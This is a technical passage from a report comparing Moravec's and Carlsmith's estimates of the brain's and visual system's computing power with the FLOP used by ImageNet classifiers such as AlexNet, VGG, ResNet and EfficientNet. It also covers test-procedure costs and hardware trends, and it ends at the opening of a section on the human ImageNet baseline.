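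Moravec accepted that the retina was untypical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. Because vision matters so much and the retina has to be thin enough for light to pass through, it may have evolved to fit more computing into the same space than ordinary brain tissue does, which would make the estimate of 10¹⁴ too high. The estimate would be too low if the rest of the brain, which doesn't need to be transparent, evolved better designs. Moravec did not say which he thought more likely.

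His argument against counting neurons is good, because a large cell with thousands of inputs surely computes more than a small cell with a few dozen. But that doesn't show that computing is proportional to volume, since much of the brain consists of long fibres that only carry signals.

Another reader, Paul Hughes, suggested that the protein scaffolding inside neurons might also compute, in which case the estimate would need to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from the output of the whole retina, so the comparison already included any mechanism inside its cells. This is an advantage over counting neurons or spikes, but it supports the estimate for the brain only if the same mechanisms do no more in the cortex than in the retina. Carlsmith gives little weight to retina-based estimates partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

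### Correcting the ratios

Consistent figures would lower both of Moravec's ratios, from 10,000 to about 1,000 by neuron count and from 100,000 to about 3,000 by volume. The retina estimate needs a correction in the other direction, from 10⁹ to about 10¹⁰, to cover everything the retina does. Together, these changes give:

- By neuron count: 10¹⁰ × 1,000 = 10¹³ for the brain
- By volume: 10¹⁰ × 3,000 = 3 × 10¹³ for the brain

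Both results fall within Moravec's published range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. This is partly luck, because his errors roughly cancel. The two methods also disagree much less than his exchange with Sandberg suggests, once the correct size is used for the retina.

### How much of the brain is visual?

Moravec did not divide his later brain estimates between vision and everything else, so this report divides them using Carlsmith's rough shares of the brain's neurons, which are 0.3% to 3% for V1 and 1% to 10% for the whole visual cortex.

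The larger share is the relevant one for a classifier because recognising an object takes the regions that come after V1 as well as V1 itself, which mostly responds to simple features in small patches of the image. One percent to 10% of 10¹³ instructions per second is 10¹¹ to 10¹², and the same share of 10¹⁴ is 10¹² to 10¹³.

The top of Carlsmith's range, 10% of the brain's neurons, looks high. He cites counts of 10 to 20 billion neurons for the entire cerebral cortex, so 10% of the brain's 100 billion would be at least half of the cortex's neurons. The bottom of the range matches Moravec's early essays, in which he wrote that seeing images requires about a billion neurons, out of roughly 100 billion in animals of near-human intelligence. At his later rate of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, a billion neurons would need 10¹² instructions per second.

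An estimate based on volume, however, should use the visual system's share of the brain's volume. The cortex and the fibres beneath it fill most of the skull but hold only 10% to 20% of the brain's neurons. Visual cortex must therefore make up a larger share of the brain's volume than of its neurons, so the upper half of the range is the better guess for a volume-based estimate.

The rest of the visual system hardly affects these totals. Even at 10¹⁰ each, two retinas add only 2 × 10¹⁰. The bigger uncertainty is what the visual cortex uses its neurons for, which Carlsmith gives as a reason for caution about estimates based on that region. Learning, attention and memory presumably take some of the capacity that this calculation assigns to vision.

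### What vision programs could do at each speed

Moravec had another way of judging how much computing vision takes, which did not involve the brain at all. By 1998 researchers had been writing vision programs for thirty years, and he listed what a computer needed for each kind of task when it worked on live images:

- 1 MIPS: track a white line or a white spot on a mottled background
- 10 MIPS: follow a complex patch of grey tones, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did
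- 100 MIPS: follow something moderately unpredictable, such as a road
- 1,000 MIPS: build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings
- 10,000 MIPS: find three-dimensional objects in clutter, such as one part in a bin full of them

The last entry is an extrapolation. Programs on 10-MIPS computers had picked parts out of bins in about an hour, so a computer a thousand times as fast would need about four seconds. Moravec stopped there because, as he put it, research careers were too short and computer memories too small for anything much more elaborate.

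The scale is rough, and Moravec's own estimates changed. In 1991 *The Universal Robot* gave a billion operations per second, or 1,000 MIPS, as enough for a robot to navigate, find objects by sight and control its arms. In 1998 he estimated that finding objects in clutter would alone take ten times as much. The scale's entry for spatial awareness held up better. In 2004 Moravec reported that the company Seegrid was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight with about a billion operations per second on board.

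In the units used for the brain, the list ends at 10¹⁰ instructions per second, a tenth of the lowest estimate for the human visual system. It doesn't include naming whatever is in front of the camera, which people do without effort. The programs that find a part in a bin are given a description of the part in advance, so the list gives no direct figure for the kind of recognition that ImageNet tests. But it suggests that 10¹¹ is not absurdly low for human vision, since computers could already do many useful visual tasks with a tenth of that.

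### The resulting range

The estimates for the human visual system range from about 10¹¹ to 10¹³ instructions per second. All figures in the table use this unit, at ten images a second.

| Route | Whole brain | V1 alone | Whole visual system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s essay, every operation applied everywhere | not used | not used | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| 1970s essay, after Moravec's reduction | not used | not used | 10¹¹ |
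| Scaling by neuron count (1988) | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 3 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ to 10¹² |
| Scaling by volume (1998) | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Corrected ratios, with the retina at 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁰ to 9 × 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹² |

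## How much computing did AlexNet, VGG and ResNet need to classify one image?

One forward pass on one crop takes about 1.4 billion FLOP in AlexNet, 31 billion in the 16-layer version of VGG and 23 billion in the deepest ResNet. Anyone who knows the sizes of a network's layers can work these figures out by hand, because the cost of a convolutional layer is a simple product:

multiply-adds = output positions × filters × filter height × filter width × input channels

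A channel is a grid of numbers covering the whole image. The crop starts with three channels, one per colour, and each convolutional layer produces one channel per filter. Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of outputs the layer produces, and multiplying the other three gives the number of multiply-adds each output needs.

### AlexNet, layer by layer

A filter R pixels wide that moves U pixels at a time fits in (W − R)/U + 1 positions across an image W pixels wide. AlexNet's first filters are 11 pixels wide and move 4 pixels at a time, so on a 227 × 227 pixel crop they have (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions in each direction.

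The AlexNet paper gives the width of the crop as 224 pixels, but the first layer's filters would then have 54.25 positions across the image. Later counts, such as the one in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), therefore use 227 pixels, which gives 55 positions. The AlexNet paper also lists 253,440 neurons for this layer, which fits neither width, but using that number would change the network's total computing by less than 2%.

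The whole network then comes to:

- Layer 1: 55 × 55 × 96 × 11 × 11 × 3 ≈ 105 million multiply-adds
- Layer 2: 27 × 27 × 256 × 5 × 5 × 48 ≈ 224 million
- Layer 3: 13 × 13 × 384 × 3 × 3 × 256 ≈ 150 million
- Layer 4: 13 × 13 × 384 × 3 × 3 × 192 ≈ 112 million
- Layer 5: 13 × 13 × 256 × 3 × 3 × 192 ≈ 75 million
- Three fully connected layers: 9,216 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 4,096 + 4,096 × 1,000 ≈ 59 million

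Pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, shrinks the grid from 55 positions to 27 and then 13. It involves no multiplication and takes almost no computing.

The exact sum for AlexNet is 724 million multiply-adds per image, or 1.45 × 10⁹ FLOP. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* gives the same total, as does Abdelouahab, Pelcat and colleagues' 2018 survey of chips for running such networks, *Accelerating CNN inference on FPGAs*. The fully connected layers hold 96% of AlexNet's weights but do only 8% of its computation, because they use each weight once per image.

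Dividing AlexNet between two graphics processors lowers the total quite a lot. In layers 2, 4 and 5, each filter takes input only from the half of the network on its own processor, so a layer 2 filter covers only 48 of the 96 channels that layer 1 produces. Without that division, the network would need about 1.14 billion multiply-adds.

### VGG

In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) tested the effect of depth alone. They stacked more and more layers of 3-by-3-pixel filters, the smallest that can distinguish left from right and up from down. Three stacked layers cover a 7-by-7 patch. With C channels throughout, they need 3 × 9 × C² = 27C² multiply-adds per position, compared with 49C² for a single layer of 7-by-7 filters.

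The filters are cheap, but VGG applies them everywhere. They move one pixel at a time, so the first two layers work at all 224 × 224 positions. The second layer has 64 filters and 64 input channels:

224 × 224 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 64 ≈ 1.85 billion multiply-adds

One convolutional layer in VGG-16 needs two and a half times as many multiply-adds as all of AlexNet. VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers together need 15.35 billion, and its three fully connected layers bring the total to 15.5 billion. VGG-19 has three more convolutional layers and needs 19.6 billion.

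The ResNet paper gives 15.3 billion multiply-adds for VGG-16 and 19.6 billion for VGG-19. The VGG-19 figure includes the fully connected layers. The VGG-16 figure leaves them out, but they would add less than 1%.

### The networks side by side

The table also includes two versions of ResNet and what He and colleagues call model C, the largest of the six networks behind the February 2015 result. Depth is the number of layers with weights.

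| Network | Year | Depth | Top-5 error, one crop | Multiply-adds (billions) | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 8 | 19.8% | 0.724 | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 9.9% | 15.5 | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| VGG-19 | 2014 | 19 | 9.0% (see below) | 19.6 | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| Model C | February 2015 | 22 | 7.4% (ten crops) | 53.0 | 1.06 × 10¹¹ |
| ResNet-50 | December 2015 | 50 | 7.8% | 3.86 | 7.7 × 10⁹ |
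| ResNet-152 | December 2015 | 152 | 6.7% | 11.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |

The errors, except model C's, are the single-crop figures from Abdelouahab and colleagues. Their figure for VGG-19 is probably too low, because it matches the one Simonyan and Zisserman got by running the network over the whole picture, and *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* puts the real gap between the two VGG networks at 0.1 percentage points.

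The published computing figures closely match the totals from adding up each network's layers. "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" gives 3.8 billion multiply-adds for ResNet-50, and the layers in its table add up to 3.86 billion. For ResNet-152, the sum matches the published 11.3 billion. "Delving Deep into Rectifiers" counts "operations" without defining them, but its figure for VGG-19, 1.96 × 10¹⁰, matches that network's number of multiply-adds, so an operation must be a multiply-add. The layers of the paper's model C add up to 53.5 billion, within 1% of the published figure.

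All these numbers count the operations in the formula, but a processor can sometimes get the same outputs with fewer. Computing a 2-by-2 block of outputs with a 3-by-3 filter takes 4 × 9 = 36 multiplications. The Winograd transform takes only 16, but it requires some extra additions. It therefore reduces total FLOP by a factor of less than 2.25, which is too small to matter in a comparison with Moravec's figures.

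### Why ResNet was more accurate than VGG and cheaper

By the end of 2014, adding more layers had stopped improving accuracy. When Simonyan and Zisserman trained and tested networks on images whose shorter side was always 256 pixels, top-5 error fell from 10.4% with 11 layers to 8.8% with 16, but was 9.0% with 19.

The Microsoft team met the same obstacle, and in the February paper they made their network wider instead of deeper. Widening every layer by half gives it 1.5 times as many filters, each covering 1.5 times as many channels, so the amount of computing is multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Model C is as deep as the team's model B but has 1.5 to 1.75 times as many filters in most layers, and it needs 53.0 billion multiply-adds compared with 23.2 billion for model B. The wider network lowered the single-network error from 6.27% to 5.71%.

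Ten months later the same four researchers found a way to make depth useful again. They first trained two ordinary networks, with 18 and 34 layers, and the deeper one had a higher top-1 error, 28.5% against 27.9%. It also made more errors on the training pictures, so the cause could not be overfitting, in which a network learns its training pictures too closely and does badly on new ones. A 34-layer network could in principle do as well on the training pictures as the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the rest pass their input through unchanged, but training was evidently failing to find that solution.

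Their remedy was a shortcut that carries the input of a small group of layers around the group and adds it to the group's output:

y = F(x) + x

Here x is the input and F is whatever the layers compute. The layers now pass x through unchanged when F is zero, which training can achieve by shrinking the weights. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's top-1 error dropped to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed, at 27.9%. The shortcuts need only some additions, so the 34-layer network uses 3.6 billion multiply-adds with or without them.

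ResNet needs little computation because of its layout, not its shortcuts, which explain its accuracy. Its first layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, and a pooling step follows immediately, so the grid shrinks to 56 by 56 before most of the computation happens. ResNet-152 does about 1% of its computation before that point, while VGG-16 does 30% of its computation on grids larger than 56 by 56.

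ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 also save by doing their 3-by-3 filtering on fewer channels. A group of three layers, which the designers call a bottleneck, first uses 1-by-1 filters to reduce 256 channels to 64, then applies 3-by-3 filters to those 64, and then expands the result to 256 channels again. On a 56-by-56 grid that costs:

- Reducing: 56 × 56 × 64 × 1 × 1 × 256 ≈ 51 million
- Filtering: 56 × 56 × 64 × 3 × 3 × 64 ≈ 116 million
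- Expanding: 56 × 56 × 256 × 1 × 1 × 64 ≈ 51 million

A typical ResNet bottleneck needs 218 million multiply-adds. A VGG layer that applies 256 filters of 3 by 3 to all 256 channels of the same grid needs 1.85 billion, more than eight times as many. ResNet doubles the number of filters whenever the grid's width halves, so a typical bottleneck needs 218 million throughout the network. At 218 million each, ResNet-152's 50 bottlenecks account for 10.9 billion of its 11.3 billion multiply-adds.

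The experiments roughly separate the two effects. The 34-layer network without shortcuts had a top-5 error of 10.0% on ten crops, close to the 9.3% the ResNet team measured for VGG-16, with less than a quarter of the computing. Adding shortcuts lowered the error to 7.8%. So most of the reduction in computing did not depend on the shortcuts. Part of it may also be due to better training, since the ResNet team rescaled the outputs of every convolutional layer (batch normalisation) and the VGG team did not.

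VGG used a lot of computing for its accuracy, even by the standards of its time. GoogLeNet, the Google network that won the 2014 contest, needed 1.58 billion multiply-adds, about a tenth of VGG-16's total. Abdelouahab and colleagues put GoogLeNet's single-crop error at 10.1%, nearly the same as VGG-16's.

### What a published score costs

Contest entrants care about accuracy, so they have no reason to stop after one pass through the network. According to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, the error rate measured on a single crop of each image is closer to what people would get in practice.

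AlexNet's published error of 16.4% came from five networks, each run on ten crops of the image. That is 50 passes, or 7 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per image. A single AlexNet run on ten crops had an error of 18.2%, so using five networks lowered the error by 1.8 percentage points but took five times as much computing.

Simonyan and Zisserman usually ran VGG-19's convolutional layers over the whole picture at once, which avoids repeating work where crops overlap. Doing this at three sizes, on both the picture and its mirror image, gave a top-5 error of 7.5%. For a square picture, all six runs together take roughly 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Using 150 separate crops instead lowered the error to 7.4% but takes 5.9 × 10¹² FLOP, about seven times as much. They did not think the gain was worth the extra time.

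### An estimate for the 4.94% result

The February paper does not give the total computing behind its score, but it describes the procedure in enough detail to estimate it. At each image size, the team ran all six networks over the whole picture and its mirror image and averaged the scores. The calculation below assumes a square picture.

**The networks.** Four of the six appear in the paper's table of single-network results: two of model A, one of model B and one of model C. The team had trained only one model C, so the other two were probably As or Bs. With one of each, a single crop through all six networks takes

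53.0 + 3 × 19.0 + 2 × 23.2 ≈ 156 billion multiply-adds

He et al. list results for model A with the shorter side at 256, 384 and 480 pixels, and the estimate assumes that all six networks used these sizes. The computing needed for the convolutional layers grows in proportion to the image's area. Compared with a 224-pixel crop, the three sizes need 1.31, 2.94 and 4.59 times as much computing, or 8.84 times as much in total.

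**The mirror image** doubles everything, and so does counting each multiply-add as two FLOP:

156 × 10⁹ × 8.84 × 2 × 2 ≈ 5.5 × 10¹² FLOP

The fully connected layers have to run once for every 14-by-14 window in the last convolutional layer's output. At 480 pixels that output is a 30-by-30 grid, which has 17 × 17 = 289 such windows, and the three sizes together have 419. Each window takes about 153 million multiply-adds in models A and B and 252 million in model C, for a total of 1.02 billion across all six networks. With the mirror image, this adds another 1.7 × 10¹² FLOP.

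The full test procedure therefore takes about **7 × 10¹² FLOP per image**, or closer to 10¹³ for a common 4:3 photograph, which is a third larger in area. If the two unknown networks were both As or both Bs, the total would change by only a few percent. The sizes matter more, because the largest accounts for over half of the computation.

Seven trillion FLOP is about 70 times the computing needed for one pass through model C. Much of that computing reduced the error very little. Model A had an error of 7.03% using 384 pixels alone, and adding the other two sizes roughly tripled the computing and lowered the error to 6.28%. Model C on its own, with every size and the mirror image, needed about 2.3 × 10¹² FLOP and reached 5.71%. The trained human's error was 5.1%, so in February 2015 the team had no single network that beat the human score and needed all six to do it.

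### The same estimate for ResNet

ResNet-152 did beat it alone. With the shorter side at 224, 256, 384, 480 and 640 pixels, its top-5 error was 4.49%. (This was on the 50,000 validation pictures, as was model C's 5.71%, while 4.94% comes from the secret test set.) The five sizes cost 18 times as much as a single crop. If the team used mirror images as before, the total for a square picture is

11.3 × 10⁹ × 18 × 2 × 2 ≈ 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP

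or about a ninth of the February procedure. ResNet has only one small fully connected layer, so the window-by-window cost disappears.

The contest result of 3.57% again came from six networks. Two had 152 layers, and the paper specifies only that the six differed in depth. If the other four had between 34 and 101 layers, running a single crop through all six takes 37 to 53 billion multiply-adds, no more than model C took by itself. Using five sizes with mirror images raises the total to between 2.7 × 10¹² and 3.8 × 10¹² FLOP per image.

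## Did the classifiers use more or less computing than the estimates called for?

At ten images a second, AlexNet needs about 14 times as much computing as Moravec's retina estimate, ResNet-152 about 230 times and VGG-16 about 310 times. The estimates for the whole visual system, which range from 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second, are the fairer comparison, and by that standard the classifiers seem to need little computing. AlexNet falls below the range, and the other two fall in its lower part.

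| What runs | FLOP/s at ten images a second | Multiple of the retina estimate | Against the visual-system range |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, one crop | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 14 | below |
| ResNet-50, one crop | 7.7 × 10¹⁰ | 77 | just below |
| ResNet-152, one crop | 2.3 × 10¹¹ | 230 | lower part |
| VGG-16, one crop | 3.1 × 10¹¹ | 310 | lower part |
| Model C, one crop | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1,100 | middle |
| AlexNet, full test procedure | 7 × 10¹¹ | 700 | near the middle |
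| ResNet-152 alone, all sizes | 8 × 10¹² | 8,000 | near the top |
| Six ResNets (3.57% error) | 2.7 to 3.8 × 10¹³ | 27,000 to 38,000 | above |
| February 2015 procedure (4.94% error) | 7 × 10¹³ | 70,000 | above |

AlexNet's first layer, which mostly detects edges and patches of colour, takes 2.1 × 10⁹ FLOP/s at this rate, about twice the retina estimate. The remaining layers, which recognise the object, take six times as much as the first. AlexNet as a whole needs roughly the corrected retina estimate of 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, while ResNet-152 and VGG-16 need 20 to 30 times that estimate.

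At ten images a second, the February 2015 procedure comes close to Moravec's figure for the entire brain, 10¹⁴, and reaches it for ordinary 4:3 photographs. That is a demanding rate for a full test procedure. People can recognise pictures that fast, but Carlsmith notes that they take much longer to assign ImageNet labels. If a person spends a minute on each picture, a visual system running at 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations per second would perform 6 × 10¹² to 6 × 10¹⁴ operations per picture. The Microsoft program used about 7 × 10¹², near the bottom of that range.

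### Correcting for image size

Moravec's images have a million points, about 20 times as many as the crop has pixels. Since computing grows with the picture's area, one of these networks would need about 20 times as much computing for a million-pixel picture.

| | Operations per point, per image | Per second, at a million points and ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Retina estimate | 100 | 10⁹ |
| Retina estimate, corrected | 1,000 | 10¹⁰ |
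| AlexNet | 29,000 | 2.9 × 10¹¹ |
| ResNet-50 | 150,000 | 1.5 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-152 | 450,000 | 4.5 × 10¹² |
| VGG-16 | 620,000 | 6.2 × 10¹² |
| Model C | 2.1 million | 2.1 × 10¹³ |
| Visual-system estimates | 10,000 to 1 million | 10¹¹ to 10¹³ |

AlexNet now falls inside the visual-system range, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 are in its upper half, and model C is above it.

A factor of 20 is probably too large a correction. If each pixel's three colour values count separately, a million signals is only 6.6 times the crop's input. The optic nerve also serves the whole visual field. The vision scientist Kate Storrs pointed out to Carlsmith that people do not see crisply, or in colour, at the edges of that field, so a glance at one object doesn't use all million fibres equally. Classifiers also gain little from very large pictures. In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) enlarged the input of a small network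 in steps up to 560 by 560 pixels, and each step improved accuracy less than the one before. The fair figure for each network lies between its figures in the two tables.

### What a tenfold error would change

Any of the inputs could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten: the instructions per detection, the ratio of brain to retina, the share of the brain that handles vision, or the correction for image size.

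Even after a tenfold change, ResNet-152 and VGG-16 would need more computing than the retina estimate, and VGG-16 would need far less than Moravec's whole-brain figure. That figure is 320 times VGG-16's single-crop rate, and would still be 16 times its rate with million-pixel pictures.

AlexNet's position is much less secure. It is only seven times below the bottom of the visual-system range, so a tenfold error could put it inside. It is 14 times above the retina estimate, and a tenfold error would leave the two about equal, given how loosely instructions convert to FLOP. ResNet-152 and VGG-16 would fall below the visual-system range if their figures were ten times lower, but would stay inside it if they were ten times higher. So one pass through any of the three needed no more computing than the visual-system estimates call for, unless the correction for image size and another tenfold error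 are both in the same direction. The figures are too close to tell whether the classifiers needed less.

### The same score for far less computing

The designers of the 2012 to 2015 classifiers were mainly trying to reduce errors. Tan and Le, at Google, also tried to reduce computing. Using a single crop of each image, their network EfficientNet-B2 matched the trained human's top-5 error of 5.1%. It used 1.0 billion multiply-adds, or 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, per image, about 3,500 times less than the full procedure of February 2015.

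Much of the reduction in computing comes from replacing ordinary convolutions with depthwise convolutions followed by 1-by-1 layers. With 128 input channels, an ordinary 3-by-3 convolution needs 9 × 128 = 1,152 multiply-adds for each output. A depthwise convolution filters each channel separately, which takes 9 multiply-adds, and the 1-by-1 layer then mixes the channels, which takes 128 more. The total is 137, about an eighth as many.

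Tan and Le let a computer search for a good arrangement of such layers, scoring each candidate by

accuracy × (FLOP / target)^−0.07

Doubling a network's computation therefore lowered its score by about 5%, so the search kept extra computation only when it raised accuracy enough to make up for this. The search produced a small network, B0, which the researchers then enlarged in a fixed proportion. Each step multiplies the number of layers by 1.2, the number of channels by 1.1 and the side of the picture by 1.15. Computation grows with the square of the last two, so each step multiplies it by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. The researchers had found that enlarging only one of the three soon stops improving accuracy.

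At ten images a second, EfficientNet-B2 needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, a fifth of the lowest visual-system estimate. Its input is 260 by 260 pixels, and scaling that up to a million pixels would raise the requirement to about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, which is within the range of the estimates. Even so, a human-level score on this benchmark clearly takes much less computing than the networks of 2015 used. Those networks came close to the visual-system estimates partly because their design was inefficient.

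### From classifiers back to the brain

Carlsmith makes the comparison in reverse. He takes a classifier's computing as known and uses it to estimate the brain's:

brain FLOP/s = 10¹⁰ × k / s

The 10¹⁰ is EfficientNet-B2 at ten images a second. (His starting figure counts multiply-adds, so his results should all be doubled.) The number k is how many times more computing a classifier would need to be fully human-level at recognising images. The number s is the share of the brain's capacity that goes to tasks like image classification while a person performs them. Neither is known, so he tries three combinations:

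| Case | Share of visual processing used | Share of the brain (s) | Extra computing (k) | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| Middle | 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ |
| High | 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The lowest value of k corrects only for image size. The middle value is roughly the extra computing used by BiT-L, a later classifier that copes better with photographs unlike its training set. For the highest value, Carlsmith multiplies by another factor of ten, and says he "basically just pulled this number out of thin air". The result also depends on the task chosen. EfficientDet-D7, which has to locate every object in a picture as well as name it, uses about 300 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2.

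The evidence on s comes from recordings of neurons. Cadena and colleagues (2019), whom Carlsmith cites, recorded 307 neurons in the V1 of monkeys. In about half of them, the picture on display explained more than 15% of the variation in firing, and the average for that half was 28%. A model built on a network trained to classify objects could predict about half of this explainable part. Multiplying the three gives

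0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%

Carlsmith treats 7% as a minimum for V1 and thinks the figure may be much higher in other regions. But predicting 7% of the variance in a region's activity is different from doing 7% of its work. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that simple models describe 30% of the variance in V1, and that a trivial fact about a computer could account for half of the variance in its transistors.

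The rest of the activity in V1 may also be useful. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to pictures also respond to the animal's own movements, and their response to an identical picture changes with where the mouse judges itself to be in a virtual maze. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), Storrs found it hard to say how much of the visual system's task an image-recognition network captures.

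Larger networks also leave the question open. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf compared more than 600 models with eight sets of brain recordings. Models trained with more computation and data matched the recordings better, but with diminishing returns.

Carlsmith's biggest hesitation is that s may not be a meaningful quantity. He asks, "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" A wheelbarrow saves some of the work a horse would otherwise do, but it doesn't do a portion of what legs do, so it's hard to see why the answer should be a tenth, a thousandth or even "at least a millionth". If a classifier relates to the visual cortex in the same way, even a very cautious value of s is no safer than a bold one.

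This objection is weaker against the tables of how much computing the classifiers used, because those tables require no value of s. But it applies again if someone concludes from the tables that the classifiers saw more efficiently than people do.

The low case gives the same range for the brain that Moravec published, 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The two approaches therefore agree if classification uses a tenth of the visual cortex's capacity and a network using ten times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2 would classify images as well as people do. Under the middle assumptions, Moravec's figures are 10 to 1,000 times too low. Carlsmith takes the exercise as weak evidence that his main range for the brain, 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, isn't much too low. The exercise can't support much more than that, because its results differ by a factor of 30,000.

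### Starting from a larger classifier

An online forum post, *Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, made the same kind of calculation with one of the most computationally demanding classifiers of its time. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CoAtNet*, combined convolutional layers with attention layers, in which each position in the picture takes a weighted sum over all the others, with weights that depend on the picture's content. Their largest network, CoAtNet-7, had 2.44 billion weights and gave the correct label as its first answer for 90.88% of ImageNet pictures, a record at the time. It needed about 2.6 × 10¹² operations for a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

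The post treats CoAtNet-7 as equivalent to V1 and scales up by number of neurons, with 86 billion in the brain and 280 million in V1:

(86 × 10⁹ / 280 × 10⁶) × 2.6 × 10¹² × 10 ≈ 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s

Dai and colleagues appear to count multiply-adds, so the figure should be about 1.6 × 10¹⁶, at least 160 times Moravec's estimates for the brain.

The result depends heavily on the choice of classifier. The same formula gives 6 × 10¹² FLOP/s for EfficientNet-B2, about 2,600 times less than for CoAtNet-7, though CoAtNet-7's top-1 accuracy is only 11 percentage points higher (90.9% against 80.1%). A method this sensitive to how much computing a company chose to use for its network provides little evidence about the brain.

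Using V1 alone also pushes the result up, because the smaller the region a classifier is supposed to match, the larger the factor for scaling up to the whole brain. If CoAtNet-7 matched the whole visual cortex, taken as 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, the brain would need 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The author used V1 alone to be cautious, leaving out mental processes that classifiers clearly don't cover.

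The author later withdrew the premise that an algorithm already did the work of one region of the brain. After collecting most of the data, they realised that the visual cortex does much more than label still pictures. Its input starts from 120 million rods, while CoAtNet-7 has about a quarter of a million pixels. The visual system also assembles a scene from the blurred fragments that the moving eye delivers, builds something like a three-dimensional model and follows movement. No program came close to people at these tasks, and the author considered not publishing the estimate.

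A similar comparison with honeybees had the same problem. guicost, a forum user who did the work as an intern at Open Philanthropy, used an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues (2004) showed a bee one picture and then had it choose among four others, from categories such as star-shaped flowers and landscapes. The bees chose the right category about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. guicost estimated that classifiers matched the bees on such tasks with about a thousandth of the computing.

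One reader objected that bees also use their eyes to detect movement and judge depth, and that a bee may recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere. The reader would have cut the factor of 1,000 to about 20 for a conclusion about more general abilities. Like EfficientNet-B2's low computing use, the bee result suggests that a program built for one narrow visual task can do it with much less computing than a brain has. Neither result shows how much computing a program would need for everything else an animal does with its eyes.

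### What the hardware of 2012 could do

Moravec's estimates were also meant to predict when machines would be fast enough. AlexNet's designers trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, a model that sold for about $500 at its launch in 2010. Each card had 512 arithmetic units running at 1.54 billion cycles a second, and each unit could do one multiply-add per cycle:

2 cards × 512 units × 1.54 × 10⁹ cycles × 2 FLOP ≈ 3.2 × 10¹² FLOP/s

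That is the peak rate, and the training run shows what the cards managed in practice. AlexNet went through its 1.28 million training pictures about 90 times. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, because it has to work out the effect of every weight and also of every layer's inputs. The whole run therefore took

1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 × 3 × 1.45 × 10⁹ ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

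Averaged over five to six days, the training computation comes to about 10¹² FLOP/s, a third of the graphics cards' peak. So roughly $1,000 worth of graphics cards already delivered computing power in the middle of the range estimated for the human visual system.

Moravec anticipated this fairly well. In 1998 he reported that the computing power available to a single AI program had doubled every year since 1990 and had reached 500 MIPS. Fourteen more doublings would give 8 × 10¹² instructions per second in 2012, which is between two and three times the peak speed of AlexNet's cards and eight times their speed in practice. The same trend passes 10¹¹, the bottom of the visual-system range, around 2006 and reaches the top around 2012.

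Moravec's price forecasts for computing to match the whole brain were, if anything, too cautious. He later recalled that in the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. According to Carlsmith, an Nvidia V100 processor capable of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s cost roughly that much by 2020. This is its peak rate for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can use, but the V100 also exceeded 10¹³ FLOP/s at ordinary precision.

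It would be easy to conclude that computer vision succeeded once the hardware reached the level of the visual system. But running AlexNet at ten images a second takes only 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and Moravec's trend reached that speed around 2003. A computer of that speed could have run the finished network, but training it would have been very slow:

1.28 × 10⁶ × 90 × 3 / 10 ≈ 3.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or 400 days

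The size of the network cancels out of this calculation. If a computer can run a network at no more than ten images a second, it would need 400 days to train that network on the same schedule. Researchers usually need many attempts to find a design that works.

One of Moravec's factory machines, 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer, would have trained AlexNet in under ten hours. The actual ratios of training speed to running speed were much smaller, because researchers were willing to wait longer. The cards that trained AlexNet worked about 70 times as fast as needed to run the network at ten images a second. For model C, the ratio was only 13 to 17.

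The date of the breakthrough therefore depended on training speed and on ImageNet's labelled pictures, which researchers did not have in 2003. That date is poor evidence for any particular estimate of the computing that vision needs. Classifiers could have started working well in 2012 whether vision needs 10¹¹ or 10¹³ operations per second.

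## What did the 2015 claim of human parity on ImageNet measure?

The human error rate in the 2015 claim, 5.1%, comes from one person. In 2014 Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at Stanford, labelled 1,500 of the contest's test pictures, and on 76 of them none of his five answers matched the official label.

### How Karpathy got 5.1%

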